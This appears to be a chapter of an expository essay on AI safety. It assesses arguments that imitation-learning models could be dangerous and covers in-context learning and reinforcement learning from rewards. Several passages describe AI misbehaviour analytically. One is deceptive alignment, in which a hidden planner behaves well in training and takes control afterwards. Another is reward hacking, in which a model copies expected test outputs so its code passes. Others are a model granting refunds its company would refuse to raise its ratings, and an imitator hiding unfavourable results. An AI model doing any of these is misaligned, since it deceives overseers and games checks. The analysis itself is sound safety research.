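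Averaging makes an imitator more reliable, but doesn't by itself produce ideas that none of the experts had. Over a long task, reliability can still lead to results that no demonstrator achieved. A player who finds a good move 90% of the time will play 40 good moves in a row in only 1.5% of games. If the good move is always the most likely one, the low-temperature imitator will play all 40 in every game.

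Low-temperature sampling also makes the imitation less faithful. At the junction, a network that always picks the likeliest action turns left on every trip, although the driver didn't. Safety arguments that depend on an imitator being indistinguishable from people are weaker when developers use low-temperature sampling.

### The case that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of people would probably not take control and then let humanity die out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that did these things would be a very poor imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who expects otherwise should have to justify every step in their account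 of how it would happen.

They make this claim only about imitators, and think that reinforcement-learning agents that plan over the long term are dangerous. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues note in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) that the leading language models are reinforcement-learning agents that developers keep close to a purely predictive base model. The safety claim therefore covers the base model but not the finished product.

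On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of Cohen and Hutter's paper agreed that imitators would be safe but rejected the paper's argument. This reader expected them to be safe because they would lack the power to take control of humanity, rather than because they would have human motives. Nobody has ever had that power, the reader argued, so history is not evidence of what people would do with it. Another reader replied that people with plenty of money seldom take big risks to get vastly more, and that a good imitator would share this disposition. The first reader thought that more than a tenth of people would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent if they could get it and spend it freely.

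The objection succeeds against the claim about taking control, but it is weaker against the claim about extinction, because people who want power usually want other people to be around.

A faithful imitator reproduces even rare behaviour about as often as it occurs among the people it copies. Suppose one writer in a million would try to start an epidemic if given the chance. A perfect imitator that copied a random writer on each run would make about a thousand attempts in a billion runs that offered the chance. Each attempt would be only as competent as the person copied, which limits the damage, but some people may be competent enough to succeed.

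### Goals inside a predictor

Cohen and Hutter then rebut six arguments that imitators would be dangerous. Most of these involve some part of the imitator taking over its behaviour. Cohen and Hutter restate each argument in their own words, and several of the originals are about a different kind of system or make a weaker claim than the restatement.

They trace what they call the Attention Director Argument to Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*. In their version, it runs as follows:

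1. To imitate people, a system has to predict what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to pay attention to and what to think about.
3. These decisions have to serve a goal, which is to predict accurately.
4. Most goals are easiest to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources.
5. The part that directs attention will notice this and seek control.

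Cohen and Hutter point out that making one accurate prediction is a short-term goal, so step 4 is already doubtful. Their main objection concerns what the attention director would learn about its own choices. Suppose it is predicting a chess player's next move and can examine either the king's side or the queen's side of the board. It needs a model of each choice's effects. In a simple model, the choice affects only the rest of the calculation and the accuracy of the prediction. In a more complex model, the choice also changes the state of a computer on Earth, and through it the outside world.

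Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no visible effect outside the computer until it finishes. The director should therefore settle on the simpler model, and will then see no way to seize resources and no reason to look for one.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the complex model needs an additional rule even if a good predictor of people already understands the Earth, including the computer it runs on. Knowing about the Earth includes, at most, knowing what the director actually does. To choose between options, the director must also predict what would follow from options it doesn't take. That requires a rule connecting each possible choice to the state of the computer, which makes the model more complex.

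This argument is convincing for a system that only calculates one prediction at a time. It assumes training favours simple models, which is plausible but not proved for neural networks. It also assumes the system's choices have no visible effects before the calculation ends. If a system can search the web or run programs while it works out its answer, some of its choices do have such effects, and it needs a model of those effects to do its job well.

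Yudkowsky's original essay is about a superintelligent question-answering machine that rewrites its own code, not an imitator. He argues that such a machine "needs goals in order to decide how to think", and that anything optimizing so powerfully is dangerous unless it shares our values. Cohen and Hutter's reply is a good reason not to apply this argument to imitators, but it doesn't refute his claim about machines that improve themselves.

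The Rational Subroutine Argument starts from Yudkowsky's 2023 remark on Twitter that a system that can simulate a person reasoning about means and ends must contain the ability to reason this way. Cohen and Hutter add the conclusion that this part of the system will try to gain control over people, then respond that a planning subroutine only returns a plan, which does nothing until something carries it out. Their response counters the added conclusion but not Yudkowsky's remark, and developers now often connect a model's output to email accounts and other tools that do carry out its plans.

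The Cartesian Demon Argument, which Paul Christiano thinks may be correct, concerns a predictor that considers a vast range of explanations for its data. One explanation is that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing the data on purpose and will insert an error when it suits them. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to pick our world from all those worth manipulating, so a simpler explanation is that the data come directly from one of those worlds, without the beings. Their reply seems right, but it depends on comparing the lengths of explanations that nobody can write out in full.

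Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is the source of the Character Destiny Argument, in which a model that has read about dangerous AI comes to act like the villains it has read about. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author can't write a plan that would take over the world, so a model that imitates the author can't either. Their reply holds for models that imitate ordinary authors, but the AI in Branwen's story also trains on rewards, and it adopts the villain's role because it expects enormous rewards for doing so.

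### Almost copying a planner

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries about models that imitate people closely but imperfectly. People plan, so a flexible model that prefers simple explanations should learn something close to human planning. But it probably won't learn the process exactly, and its planner may have different goals. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the imitator plans the same way with no limit.

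Cohen and Hutter turn this into the Simplicity of Optimality Argument:

1. "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would".
2. In some contexts, the simpler idea will fit the recorded actions.
3. In similar contexts, the imitator will therefore act optimally instead of acting like a person.
4. The optimal way to achieve X usually involves gaining control over humanity, to make sure of X.

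They object to step 2 because people never behave optimally in the sense that step 4 requires. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is working very hard, but doesn't take over the world to make sure the paper is good. An imitator capable of taking over the world should be able to tell the difference. They also object to step 3. The model has to fit all of its data, and "act like a person except in contexts A, B and C, where you act optimally" is a more complicated rule than "act like a person". If the model did learn a slightly wrong rule, further training would correct it.

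Training can correct the rule only if the data include cases where it and the correct rule lead to different choices. Suppose a company records an office worker whose tasks all end on the day they begin. A planner that looks one day ahead and a planner that looks ahead forever make the same choices on every recorded task, so both fit the training data equally well, as in the red doors example. Then someone gives each planner a task with no end, such as keeping the company's website running. The one-day planner does a day's maintenance, while the other has a reason to secure the website's power supply for decades.

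Data from many people doing many things would rule out most such mistakes. The internet has many examples of people who have open-ended responsibilities but still stop work in the evening. So Cohen and Hutter's reply is strong for a model trained on a broad sample of human behaviour, but weaker for one trained on a narrow set of demonstrations.

They also doubt that anyone could assemble a dataset of only optimal actions, since people usually can't recognize them. But developers can select for success without recognizing optimal actions, for example by keeping only programs that passed their tests and discarding attempts in which a person gave up or asked for more time. Such data still contain no takeovers, but they reflect less of the human tendency to stop when something is good enough.

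A low average loss is also weak evidence about rare situations. Suppose an imitator matches people perfectly except in one situation in a million, where it assigns a probability of only 1% to what the person would certainly do. This adds ln(100)/1,000,000, or about 0.000005, to the average loss. Nobody would notice a difference this small, even if those were the situations where the system could do serious harm.

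Krueger doesn't claim that this will happen. Mistakes in copying a person may be fairly harmless, and developers might be able to use only kinds of models that can't plan. In the original post, Krueger describes "a significant amount of uncertainty" about how much the problem matters.

### An imitator that waits

The last of the six, the Deceptive Alignment Argument, adapts an idea from the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues that introduced learned optimizers. It compares two networks that imitate people equally well during training:

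1. The first network works out what a person would do and outputs that.
2. The second contains a planner with a goal of its own. The planner's model of the world includes the facts that it is part of a program on a computer, that training changes the program when it imitates badly, and that training will one day end.
3. The planner therefore makes the network imitate people during training, so that training leaves its goal alone.
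4. After training, it pursues its goal, by taking control if it can.

The two networks have the same loss, so the loss is no reason to prefer the first. Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper argues only that deception could happen, and that its examples involve reinforcement learning. Its argument therefore must be adapted before it applies to imitators.

They first dispute step 2. Training favours the planner only as far as it helps the network predict people. To help, the planner must represent how its choices affect the current calculation. It doesn't need any beliefs about what continues after the next weight update, or about which physical object it is part of. So a planner with all the beliefs in step 2 is a more complicated and less likely product of training than the argument assumes.

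Cohen and Hutter make a good point about what training requires, but a network can learn more than that. Language models' training text includes many descriptions of how developers train them. A model needs this information to predict such text, so it could form these beliefs. It is still an open question whether a planner inside the model would apply them to its own choices, and Cohen and Hutter's argument has some force there.

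Their other reply concerns step 3. Some part of the second network must work out what a person would do. During training, the planner only has to approve that part's answer, and a fixed "yes" would do this just as well. Training should therefore replace the planner or use its weights for something more useful. The planner can't prevent this, because it can only approve or reject the answer, and rejecting it would make training change the planner more.

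We can test this with a simple formula. Let h be the probability that the imitating part gives to what the person actually did, and let g be a switch between 0 and 1 that measures how fully the planner approves. If the planner's own preferred action is always something else, the network gives the person's action the probability gh. If g is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the slope of ln(gh) with respect to z is 1 − g. This slope is the pressure that the loss puts on the switch, and it falls as the planner cooperates more fully, from 0.01 at g = 0.99 to 0.0001 at g = 0.9999.

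So the loss alone may leave a fully cooperative planner almost unchanged, and Cohen and Hutter need another mechanism to remove it. Weight decay would shrink weights that no longer help, and training might reuse them for something else. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to recognize both images and music and then trains only on images. Its ability to recognize music fades as training reuses the shared weights for images.

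The comparison fits less well if the planner shares its weights with the part that imitates human planning. Training then has to keep the planning ability because imitation needs it, and only the goal and the decision to wait are unnecessary for imitation. Cohen and Hutter answer that training would still favour the imitation over the planner's use of the same weights. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive and that sharing weights across the network complicates it.

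How quickly a surplus goal would fade depends on a network's *inductive biases*, the tendencies of its training process to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The post *How likely are malign priors over objectives* also says that researchers don't understand these biases very well. Cohen and Hutter have good reasons to think deception is an unlikely result of pure imitation, but their case depends on how networks learn in practice, so argument alone can't settle it.

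### Copying people who have goals

An imitator can pursue goals without a hidden planner, because the people it copies pursue goals. Suppose a model imitates a manager whose project is about to lose its funding. A faithful copy will look for allies, present the results favourably, and perhaps leave out the bad ones. If the funding committee closes off one route, the copy will try another, as the manager would. The model was trained only to predict the manager's next action, but its behaviour is directed at keeping the project funded.

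The outcome premise therefore still holds, though its source is the demonstrators rather than the loss. The convergence premise also holds, because people want money, influence and survival for many different purposes, and an imitator acting for someone with those purposes has the same reasons to seek these things.

The search premise holds roughly as far as the imitator can reproduce human inventiveness. To imitate an engineer on a new problem, the imitator has to find a solution that isn't in the recordings. The loss doesn't make it search beyond what an engineer would try, although fitting difficult text may give it abilities that engineers lack.

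Imitation gives less support to the coherence premise. People are only partly consistent, and a model trained to imitate millions of them learns many conflicting sets of preferences. The context determines whom the model imitates, and therefore which preferences it acts on. Low-temperature sampling makes its choices more regular, but it can still imitate people with opposing preferences in different conversations.

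Of these kinds of learning, imitation weakens the misfit premise most. The training data contains people's restraint as well as their ambition, and a good imitator learns both. But the data also includes fraud, cruelty and revenge, and the loss rewards predicting these as accurately as anything else. Even a perfect imitator would therefore be only as safe as the person it was imitating would be if they had the speed, number of copies and access to tools that its developers give it.

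## Learning from examples in the context

Suppose someone gives a language model the text "Lyon: France. Osaka: Japan. Cairo:" and it continues with "Egypt". Without the two examples, "Cairo:" could be the start of a news report or a timetable, and the model would be much less likely to name the country. More examples usually help more, and they can help even with patterns that were not in the training data. The weights don't change, so the improvement disappears if the next prompt leaves out the examples.

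The model was pretrained with an explicit objective, but when it reads a prompt, it only calculates probabilities for the next token, layer by layer. No part of the program computes a loss on the examples in the prompt or changes a weight to reduce one. The calculation could still have the same effect as minimizing a loss, and in one simple case we can check this by hand.

### One calculation, three descriptions

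Suppose a prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for y when x is 3. An ordinary program could fit y = wx by gradient descent on half the summed squared error:

L(w) = ½(w − 2)² + ½(2w − 4)².

At w = 0 the loss is 10 and its slope is −10. With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives w = 1.0 and a prediction of 3.0. The slope is now −5, so the second step gives w = 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5. The loss falls from 10 to 2.5 and then to 0.6. Further steps bring w closer to 2 and the prediction closer to the right answer, 6.

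An attention layer gets its result differently. Each example supplies a *key* and a *value*, and the current position supplies a *query*. The layer multiplies each key by the query to measure how well they match, and adds up the values weighted by these products. Standard transformers first rescale the products so that they are positive and add up to 1, but *linear attention* leaves this out. If the keys are the x's, the values are the y's and the query is 3, a linear attention layer that scales its output by 0.1 gives

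0.1·[2·(1·3) + 4·(2·3)] = 0.1·(6 + 24) = 3.0.

This is the prediction after one gradient step. Gradient descent first computes the weight, 0.1·(2·1 + 4·2) = 1.0, and then multiplies it by 3. Attention multiplies by 3 inside the sum, so it never computes the weight separately.

Hebb's rule gives the same sum if x and y are the activity at the two ends of a connection. The first example adds 0.1·2·1 = 0.2 to the connection from x to y, and the second adds 0.1·4·2 = 0.8. An input of 3 then produces an output of 3.0.

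The Hebbian description holds only for the first step of gradient descent. Gradient descent multiplies each x by the error y − wx, which equals y only while w is 0. Repeating Hebb's rule would add 1.0 to w every time, so w would reach the correct value of 2.0 on the second step and then keep growing. For a second attention layer to match the second gradient step, the first layer also has to replace the stored values 2 and 4 with the remaining errors, 1 and 2. The second layer then adds 0.1·[1·(1·3) + 2·(2·3)] = 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5.

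For a single layer, we can't tell from the formula whether the calculation has an objective, because three descriptions of it are correct and only one includes a loss. With more layers, the descriptions predict different behavior, and we can test which one matches what a trained network does.

### Small transformers that learned to fit a line

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that a linear attention layer can carry out a gradient step of this kind for any number of inputs and outputs. This doesn't imply that training would produce such a layer, so they also trained one. Each training prompt had ten examples of a new random linear rule, with ten inputs per example, and the layer had to predict the answer to a query.

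The trained layer had the same error as one gradient step with the best step size, and after a simple rescaling, its weights matched the ones in the proof. The layer and the gradient step also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. This is stronger evidence that the layer implements gradient descent than its matching error on the training tasks, because many methods would do well on those tasks. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but they closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs to speed up descent.

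These networks had trained on prompts that were small learning problems, whereas a language model only learns to predict the next token. A follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to next-token prediction. In the simplest tasks, each item in a sequence was the previous item multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus some noise. Every sequence had a new matrix, so the network had to infer it from the sequence.

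A single layer of linear attention again learned to take one gradient step, almost exactly. Standard transformers with three and seven layers had nearly the same errors as three and seven steps, respectively, of a gradient-based algorithm the researchers had worked out beforehand. The first layer joined neighbouring items into pairs, which the later layers used as training examples. The networks could then learn ordinary regression problems from a prompt, although they had never trained on any.

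Later work found that this result depends on the setting. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed a one-layer linear network trained on similar sequences. They proved that the trained network performs one step of gradient descent if the start of each sequence meets a certain condition. The condition holds, for example, if the numbers in the first item are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Without such a condition, the trained network does not in general perform plain gradient descent. Even with a bell-curve start, one step is not enough to predict the next item correctly.

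Some small networks learn an algorithm other than ordinary gradient descent, even when that would be the obvious one. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a network that trained on the outputs of ordinary gradient descent but learned a version whose step length doesn't depend on how steep the loss is. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), a two-layer transformer fitted lines about as accurately as four steps of gradient descent, although a known construction needs three layers to perform two steps.

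*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) shows how a transformer could instead solve the problem with a formula. In our example, the formula divides the sum of the products xy by the sum of the squares x², giving 10/5 = 2 without any steps. At least one of the paper's trained networks may not have used this formula either.

### Gradient descent in large language models

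In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the much bolder claim that GPT models learn from a prompt by implicitly fine-tuning themselves. They based this on the mathematical similarity between attention and gradient descent, and on experiments in which examples in the prompt had similar effects to actual fine-tuning.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) raised several objections in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* If LLaMA-7B had the weights from the proof by von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99% of the entries in its key and query matrices would be zero, but far fewer are close to zero. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples also gives the same result in any order, whereas reordering eight examples of news classification changed LLaMA-7B's predictions. This objection is weaker against a method that processes examples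 one at a time, since the result may then depend on their order. Shen and colleagues also found that learning from the prompt and fine-tuning on the same examples changed the model's output probabilities in different ways.

A more recent result is exact but proves less than it may seem to. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that adding context to a prompt has the same effect on a transformer block's output as leaving the context out and changing some of the block's weights. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended this to more realistic blocks. To see why it works, let W be the weights that multiply the result of attention, and let a be this result without the context and a′ the result with it. Then

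Wa′ = (W + ΔW)a, with ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ/|a|².

Such a ΔW exists for any context, even a page of random words, as long as a isn't zero. So the equation shows that reading a prompt can be equivalent to changing the weights, but not that this change lowers any loss.

In larger models, the examples seem to help largely by indicating which task to do. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 language models with up to 7 billion weights in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* Some of the attention units in these models, called *heads*, produce a compact code for the task. Adding this code to the model's calculations can enable the model to do the task without examples. Switching these heads off greatly reduced the benefit of examples. Other heads find earlier repetitions and copy what came next. Switching those off had little effect in the larger models, once Yin and Steinhardt excluded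 heads that did both jobs.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

A rival account starts from the idea of picking out a task. Pretraining gives the model a set of possible tasks with a prior probability for each, the examples change these probabilities, and the model predicts by averaging over the tasks:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(task | prompt)·p(answer | task, query).

Suppose the model gives prior probabilities to three rules for our number examples: 50% to "add one", 45% to "double", and 5% to "raise 2 to the power of x". The example (1, 2) fits all three. The example (2, 4) rules out "add one", which raises the probability of "double" to 90% and that of the power rule to 10%. When x is 3, the model should answer 6 with a probability of 90% and 8 with a probability of 10%.

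If the tasks really occur with these frequencies, this way of predicting has the lowest possible average loss, so pretraining pushes the model towards it. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) separates the model's error into its distance from this ideal prediction and the uncertainty that remains after the examples, such as whether the answer is 6 or 8. Only more examples can reduce that uncertainty, however good the model is.

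The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts can both be right, because the Bayesian account describes which answers a well-trained model gives, and gradient descent is one way to calculate answers. For example, von Oswald and colleagues point out that their sequence-predicting networks learned an algorithm that finds the most probable hidden matrix under the correct prior.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a consequence of the Bayesian account. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a biased coin and predicts heads with a probability of 70%. If it then invents more flips and adds them to its prompt, its predictions should still average 70%, because invented flips contain no information about the coin. The models tested included Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. Most roughly passed with 25 invented flips, but they deviated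 more often with 100. Most also failed clearly on numbers drawn from a bell curve.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They also note that rare errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip it generates, it goes wrong at least once in 22% of runs of 25 flips and 63% of runs of 100. So a model can fail the long test even if each of its predictions is nearly right.

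Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measured how much language models' deviations from Bayesian prediction worsen their predictions. They agree that language models are not exactly Bayesian, because reordering the coin flips changes their predictions. But after 256 flips, the slightly smoothed predictions of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights had a log loss only 0.020 bits per flip higher than the Bayesian ones. Predicting heads with 58% probability when the correct probability is 50% adds about the same loss. For the model with 14 billion weights, the difference was smaller, at 0.011 bits.

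Other studies differ on where the remaining errors come from. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) attributes them mainly to poor starting assumptions about the coin and finds the updates broadly correct. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models up to 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation, and found that many updates were the wrong size. After 75 heads in 100 flips, a Bayesian who started with no opinion would put the probability of heads on the next flip at 74.5%. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often moved too far towards certainty. Presenting all the flips in a single prompt changed the results, especially for smaller models, but did not remove these errors.

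*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of the algorithms that models might use to learn in context. It tested 12 pretrained models on sequences of symbols from a process that switches between four hidden states, each with its own probabilities of producing each symbol. In most of the 75 versions of the task, the models' predictions approached the best possible predictions as the sequence grew. But no single algorithm matched the models across all the versions, and the models' internal activity suggested that they used different methods for different versions.

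At the end of 2026, there is good evidence that small transformers can learn to minimize an error on the examples in a prompt, but no good evidence that large language models do this in general. In simple tests, large models often predict nearly as well as an ideal Bayesian would, apparently by several methods. *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (2026) notes that outside such tests, it is often unclear what the ideal prediction would be.

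### Two meanings of "mesa-optimization"

Von Oswald and colleagues call the process inside their networks a mesa-optimizer, the term Hubinger and colleagues introduced for a learned optimizer. The term fits because training, rather than a programmer, produced a procedure that lowers an error of its own. But in discussions of AI risk, people usually use the term for a system that plans to bring about something in the world, so evidence of a learned error-reducing procedure is easy to mistake for evidence of such planning.

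The procedure in these papers fits a small predictor to the prompt. In our example, it adjusts w to lower an error that depends only on w and the two pairs of numbers in the prompt. The procedure can't change those numbers, and once w reaches 2, more computers or a longer life would not lower the error any further. The procedure therefore doesn't meet the outcome premise, and it gives the system no reason to seek power. It doesn't meet the search premise either, because it can only move w in the direction that lowers the error.

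The networks do provide a harmless example of an inner objective that, as with the red doors, matched the intended one only in training. They had learned to predict each item from the one before it, which was right for their training sequences. When the researchers gave them regression examples as one long sequence, the networks kept pairing neighbours, including each answer with the next, unrelated input. If our prompt were the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, this method would also learn from the false pairs (2, 2) and (4, 3). The best fit to all four pairs is w = 26/25 = 1.04, so the prediction would be about 3.1 instead of 6.

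### Learning from reward in the context

The case for concern is stronger when the context contains actions and rewards. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), Laskin et al. trained a transformer on records of other systems learning:

1. They trained an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on each of many tasks, and saved every observation, action and reward from its first clumsy attempts to its final skill.
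2. They trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records from what came before it.
3. They gave the transformer a new task and an empty context. It chose actions, and its observations, actions and rewards went into the context.

The transformer's rewards rose over repeated attempts while its weights stayed fixed. Suppose it was trained on records of a learner that tries two levers and then sticks with the one that gives a reward. To predict this learner's next action, the transformer has to infer from the context which lever gave the reward. On a new machine where the other lever gives the reward, predicting in the same way leads it to pull that one. A transformer that imitated only experts that had already finished learning would not learn this, because their records contain no improvement.

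The transformer is trained with the behavioural cloning loss, which doesn't depend on how much reward it earns, but the resulting system still improves its reward. It needed less experience than the algorithm it had imitated, so it was not just replaying that algorithm's steps. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) notes that it also improved on tasks where the best choices were the opposite of those in training, which rules out simple memorization.

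The algorithm inside such a transformer may have no fixed objective. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) shows that linear attention can carry out a form of temporal-difference learning called SARSA, whose updates are in general not the gradient of any function. Liang and Lai also prove that training on a teacher's updates leads to this algorithm if the weights start close enough to it and the training tasks vary enough. Their trained networks performed well on small random tasks that were not used in training.

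Pretrained language models can also learn from reward, without special training on such records. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) tested models with 500 million to 70 billion weights on classification tasks where the models saw rewards instead of correct answers. The models improved, but learning was unstable until the researchers adjusted the method, and the models were poor at learning from their mistakes.

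Song and colleagues tested models on harder tasks. After each attempt, they put the model's answer and a numerical reward into its next prompt. In one version, they alternated between telling the model to try something different from all its earlier answers and telling it to give its best answer based on those with the highest rewards. As this record of answers and rewards grew, the model's answers improved in arithmetic puzzles, creative writing, competition mathematics and simulated science experiments. Performance fell when they removed the rewards or shortened the record, so the improvement didn't come only from having more attempts.

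Song and colleagues describe this as the model maximizing reward. A more cautious description is that the model follows an instruction to maximize it, since the prompt labels the number as a reward and explains how to use it. The two descriptions lead to nearly the same predictions while the instruction is in place, but to different predictions about what the model would do if someone removed the instruction and kept the rewards.

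### From fitting examples to changing the world

A language model that completes a list of cities and a system that learns to earn reward may both have fixed weights and a training loss based only on prediction. To turn the first into the second, the context has to include the results of the system's own outputs and a score for those results, not just examples that someone else chose. Training or instructions also have to make the system choose outputs that raise later scores instead of outputs that only fit the text so far.

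The outcome premise also requires the score to depend on the state of the world. In the arithmetic puzzles, the best way to earn reward is to write a correct calculation, and nothing outside the text has to change. In the science experiments, reward depends on what happens in a simulated laboratory, so the system has to bring about particular states of that laboratory.

Suppose a company uses a model to answer customers' emails. At first the prompt contains ten good replies, and the model writes similar ones. The company then adds a record of the model's own replies with the customers' ratings, and tells the model to get the best ratings it can. If customers who receive refunds give top ratings, the model may start granting refunds that the company would have refused. The company has changed only the prompt, not the model's weights, so tests with the old prompt would not have revealed the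 problem.

Such a system satisfies part of the search premise, because it can try new replies and keep the ones that work. It is also retargetable in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, since a different score would make the same weights produce different behaviour. The convergence premise is weaker while each task is short and the record is deleted at the end.

How long the record lasts depends partly on how much memory it takes. The transformers of Laskin et al. need a lot of memory because their context must span many attempts. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) compresses the older part of the record into a small fixed number of tokens, and its system eventually performs as well with a much shorter context. If the company saved such a summary and added it to every new prompt, the habit of granting refunds would carry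 over from one conversation to the next.

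## Adding reward, search or continual learning to an imitator

The company in the last example could also make its model's new habits permanent by changing the weights. Developers of the leading language models routinely pretrain a model by imitation, change its weights further with reinforcement learning, and then connect it to tools and let it act for long periods. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, progress from 2018 to 2023 came mainly from scaling up pretraining, and developers have since shifted towards reinforcement learning.

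The reward can come from a model of people's preferences or, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, from a program that checks the result in tasks such as mathematics and coding. With a checking program, a typical training step works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem.
2. The program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
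3. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers that beat the group's average and lowers the probability of the tokens in the others.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer counts for 0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing.

### Reward minus a penalty for drift

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Training then aims to maximize

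J(π) = E[r(x)] − β·D(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the pretrained model, π is the model in training, x is an answer, r(x) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. D is the same divergence as in variational free energy, so D(π ‖ π₀) is the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the new model's answers. The best possible model is

π*(x) = π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we can solve this equation for r(x) and substitute the result into J, which gives

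J(π) = β·ln Z − β·D(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*.

The optimum therefore multiplies the probability of each of the imitator's answers by a factor that grows with reward. Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests. It usually writes one that fails, sometimes writes a genuine solution that misses a few obscure tests, and very rarely copies the expected results into the program so that it passes every test.

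| | Failing program | Honest program | Cheating program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Pretrained model | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Optimum with β = 0.5 | 31.7% | 65.0% | 3.3% |
| Optimum with β = 0.1 | 0.1% | 79.6% | 20.3% |
| Optimum with β = 0.05 | 0.0% | 34.7% | 65.3% |

With a strong penalty, the model mostly becomes more competent, but with a weak one it goes from cheating once in a hundred attempts to cheating in most of them.

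Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as an update of beliefs. The pretrained model is the prior, and the reward is evidence about which answers are wanted. They also point out that without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. Their interpretation is correct, but it is reassuring only if the evidence is good and β is large. In the last row of the table, the update gives two thirds of the probability to something that was very unlikely under the prior.

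Search has a similar effect without changing any weights. If the pretrained model writes 16 programs and a developer keeps the one with the highest score, the developer gets a cheating program 15% of the time. With 100 programs, this rises to 63%.

### How much ability reinforcement learning adds

The formula describes an optimum, but real training can only reinforce answers that the model produces. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a group of 16 attempts will almost never contain a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the hardest problems would teach the model the most but give it no reward to learn from, so training needs some outside structure, such as a well-chosen sequence of problems, before rewards become informative on them.

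In an influential paper, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning often made models more likely to solve a problem on one attempt, but did not increase the range of problems they could solve with many attempts, and sometimes reduced it. For example, suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises one rate to 90% but lowers the other to zero. The average single-attempt success rate rises from 2% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the pretrained model has a 99% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can solve only one of them. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites later evidence from Morris and colleagues (2026) that such training mostly activates or rearranges abilities the pretrained model already has.

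The opposing view is based on what trained models do. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that models trained on checkable rewards spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. In the ProRL paper, NVIDIA researchers made the stronger claim that longer training can discover solution methods entirely absent from the pretrained model.

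Byrnes doubts this in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (July 2026). Suppose a solution takes 20 correct steps in a row, and the pretrained model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so nobody will ever see it succeed. If training raises the rate for each step to 95%, the model will succeed about 36% of the time. It can then solve a new problem using only steps it could already produce before that training.

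Byrnes also argues that an hour of computing conveys far less information in reinforcement learning than in imitation. Imitation corrects the model at every token, whereas a long attempt at a problem may return only a pass or a fail. One reader asked why companies would then spend perhaps a fifth of their training computation on reinforcement learning. Byrnes replied that it changes the model only a little, but that the change matters a great deal to the companies, and that nobody knows how to get the same improvement by imitation unless a better model already exists to copy.

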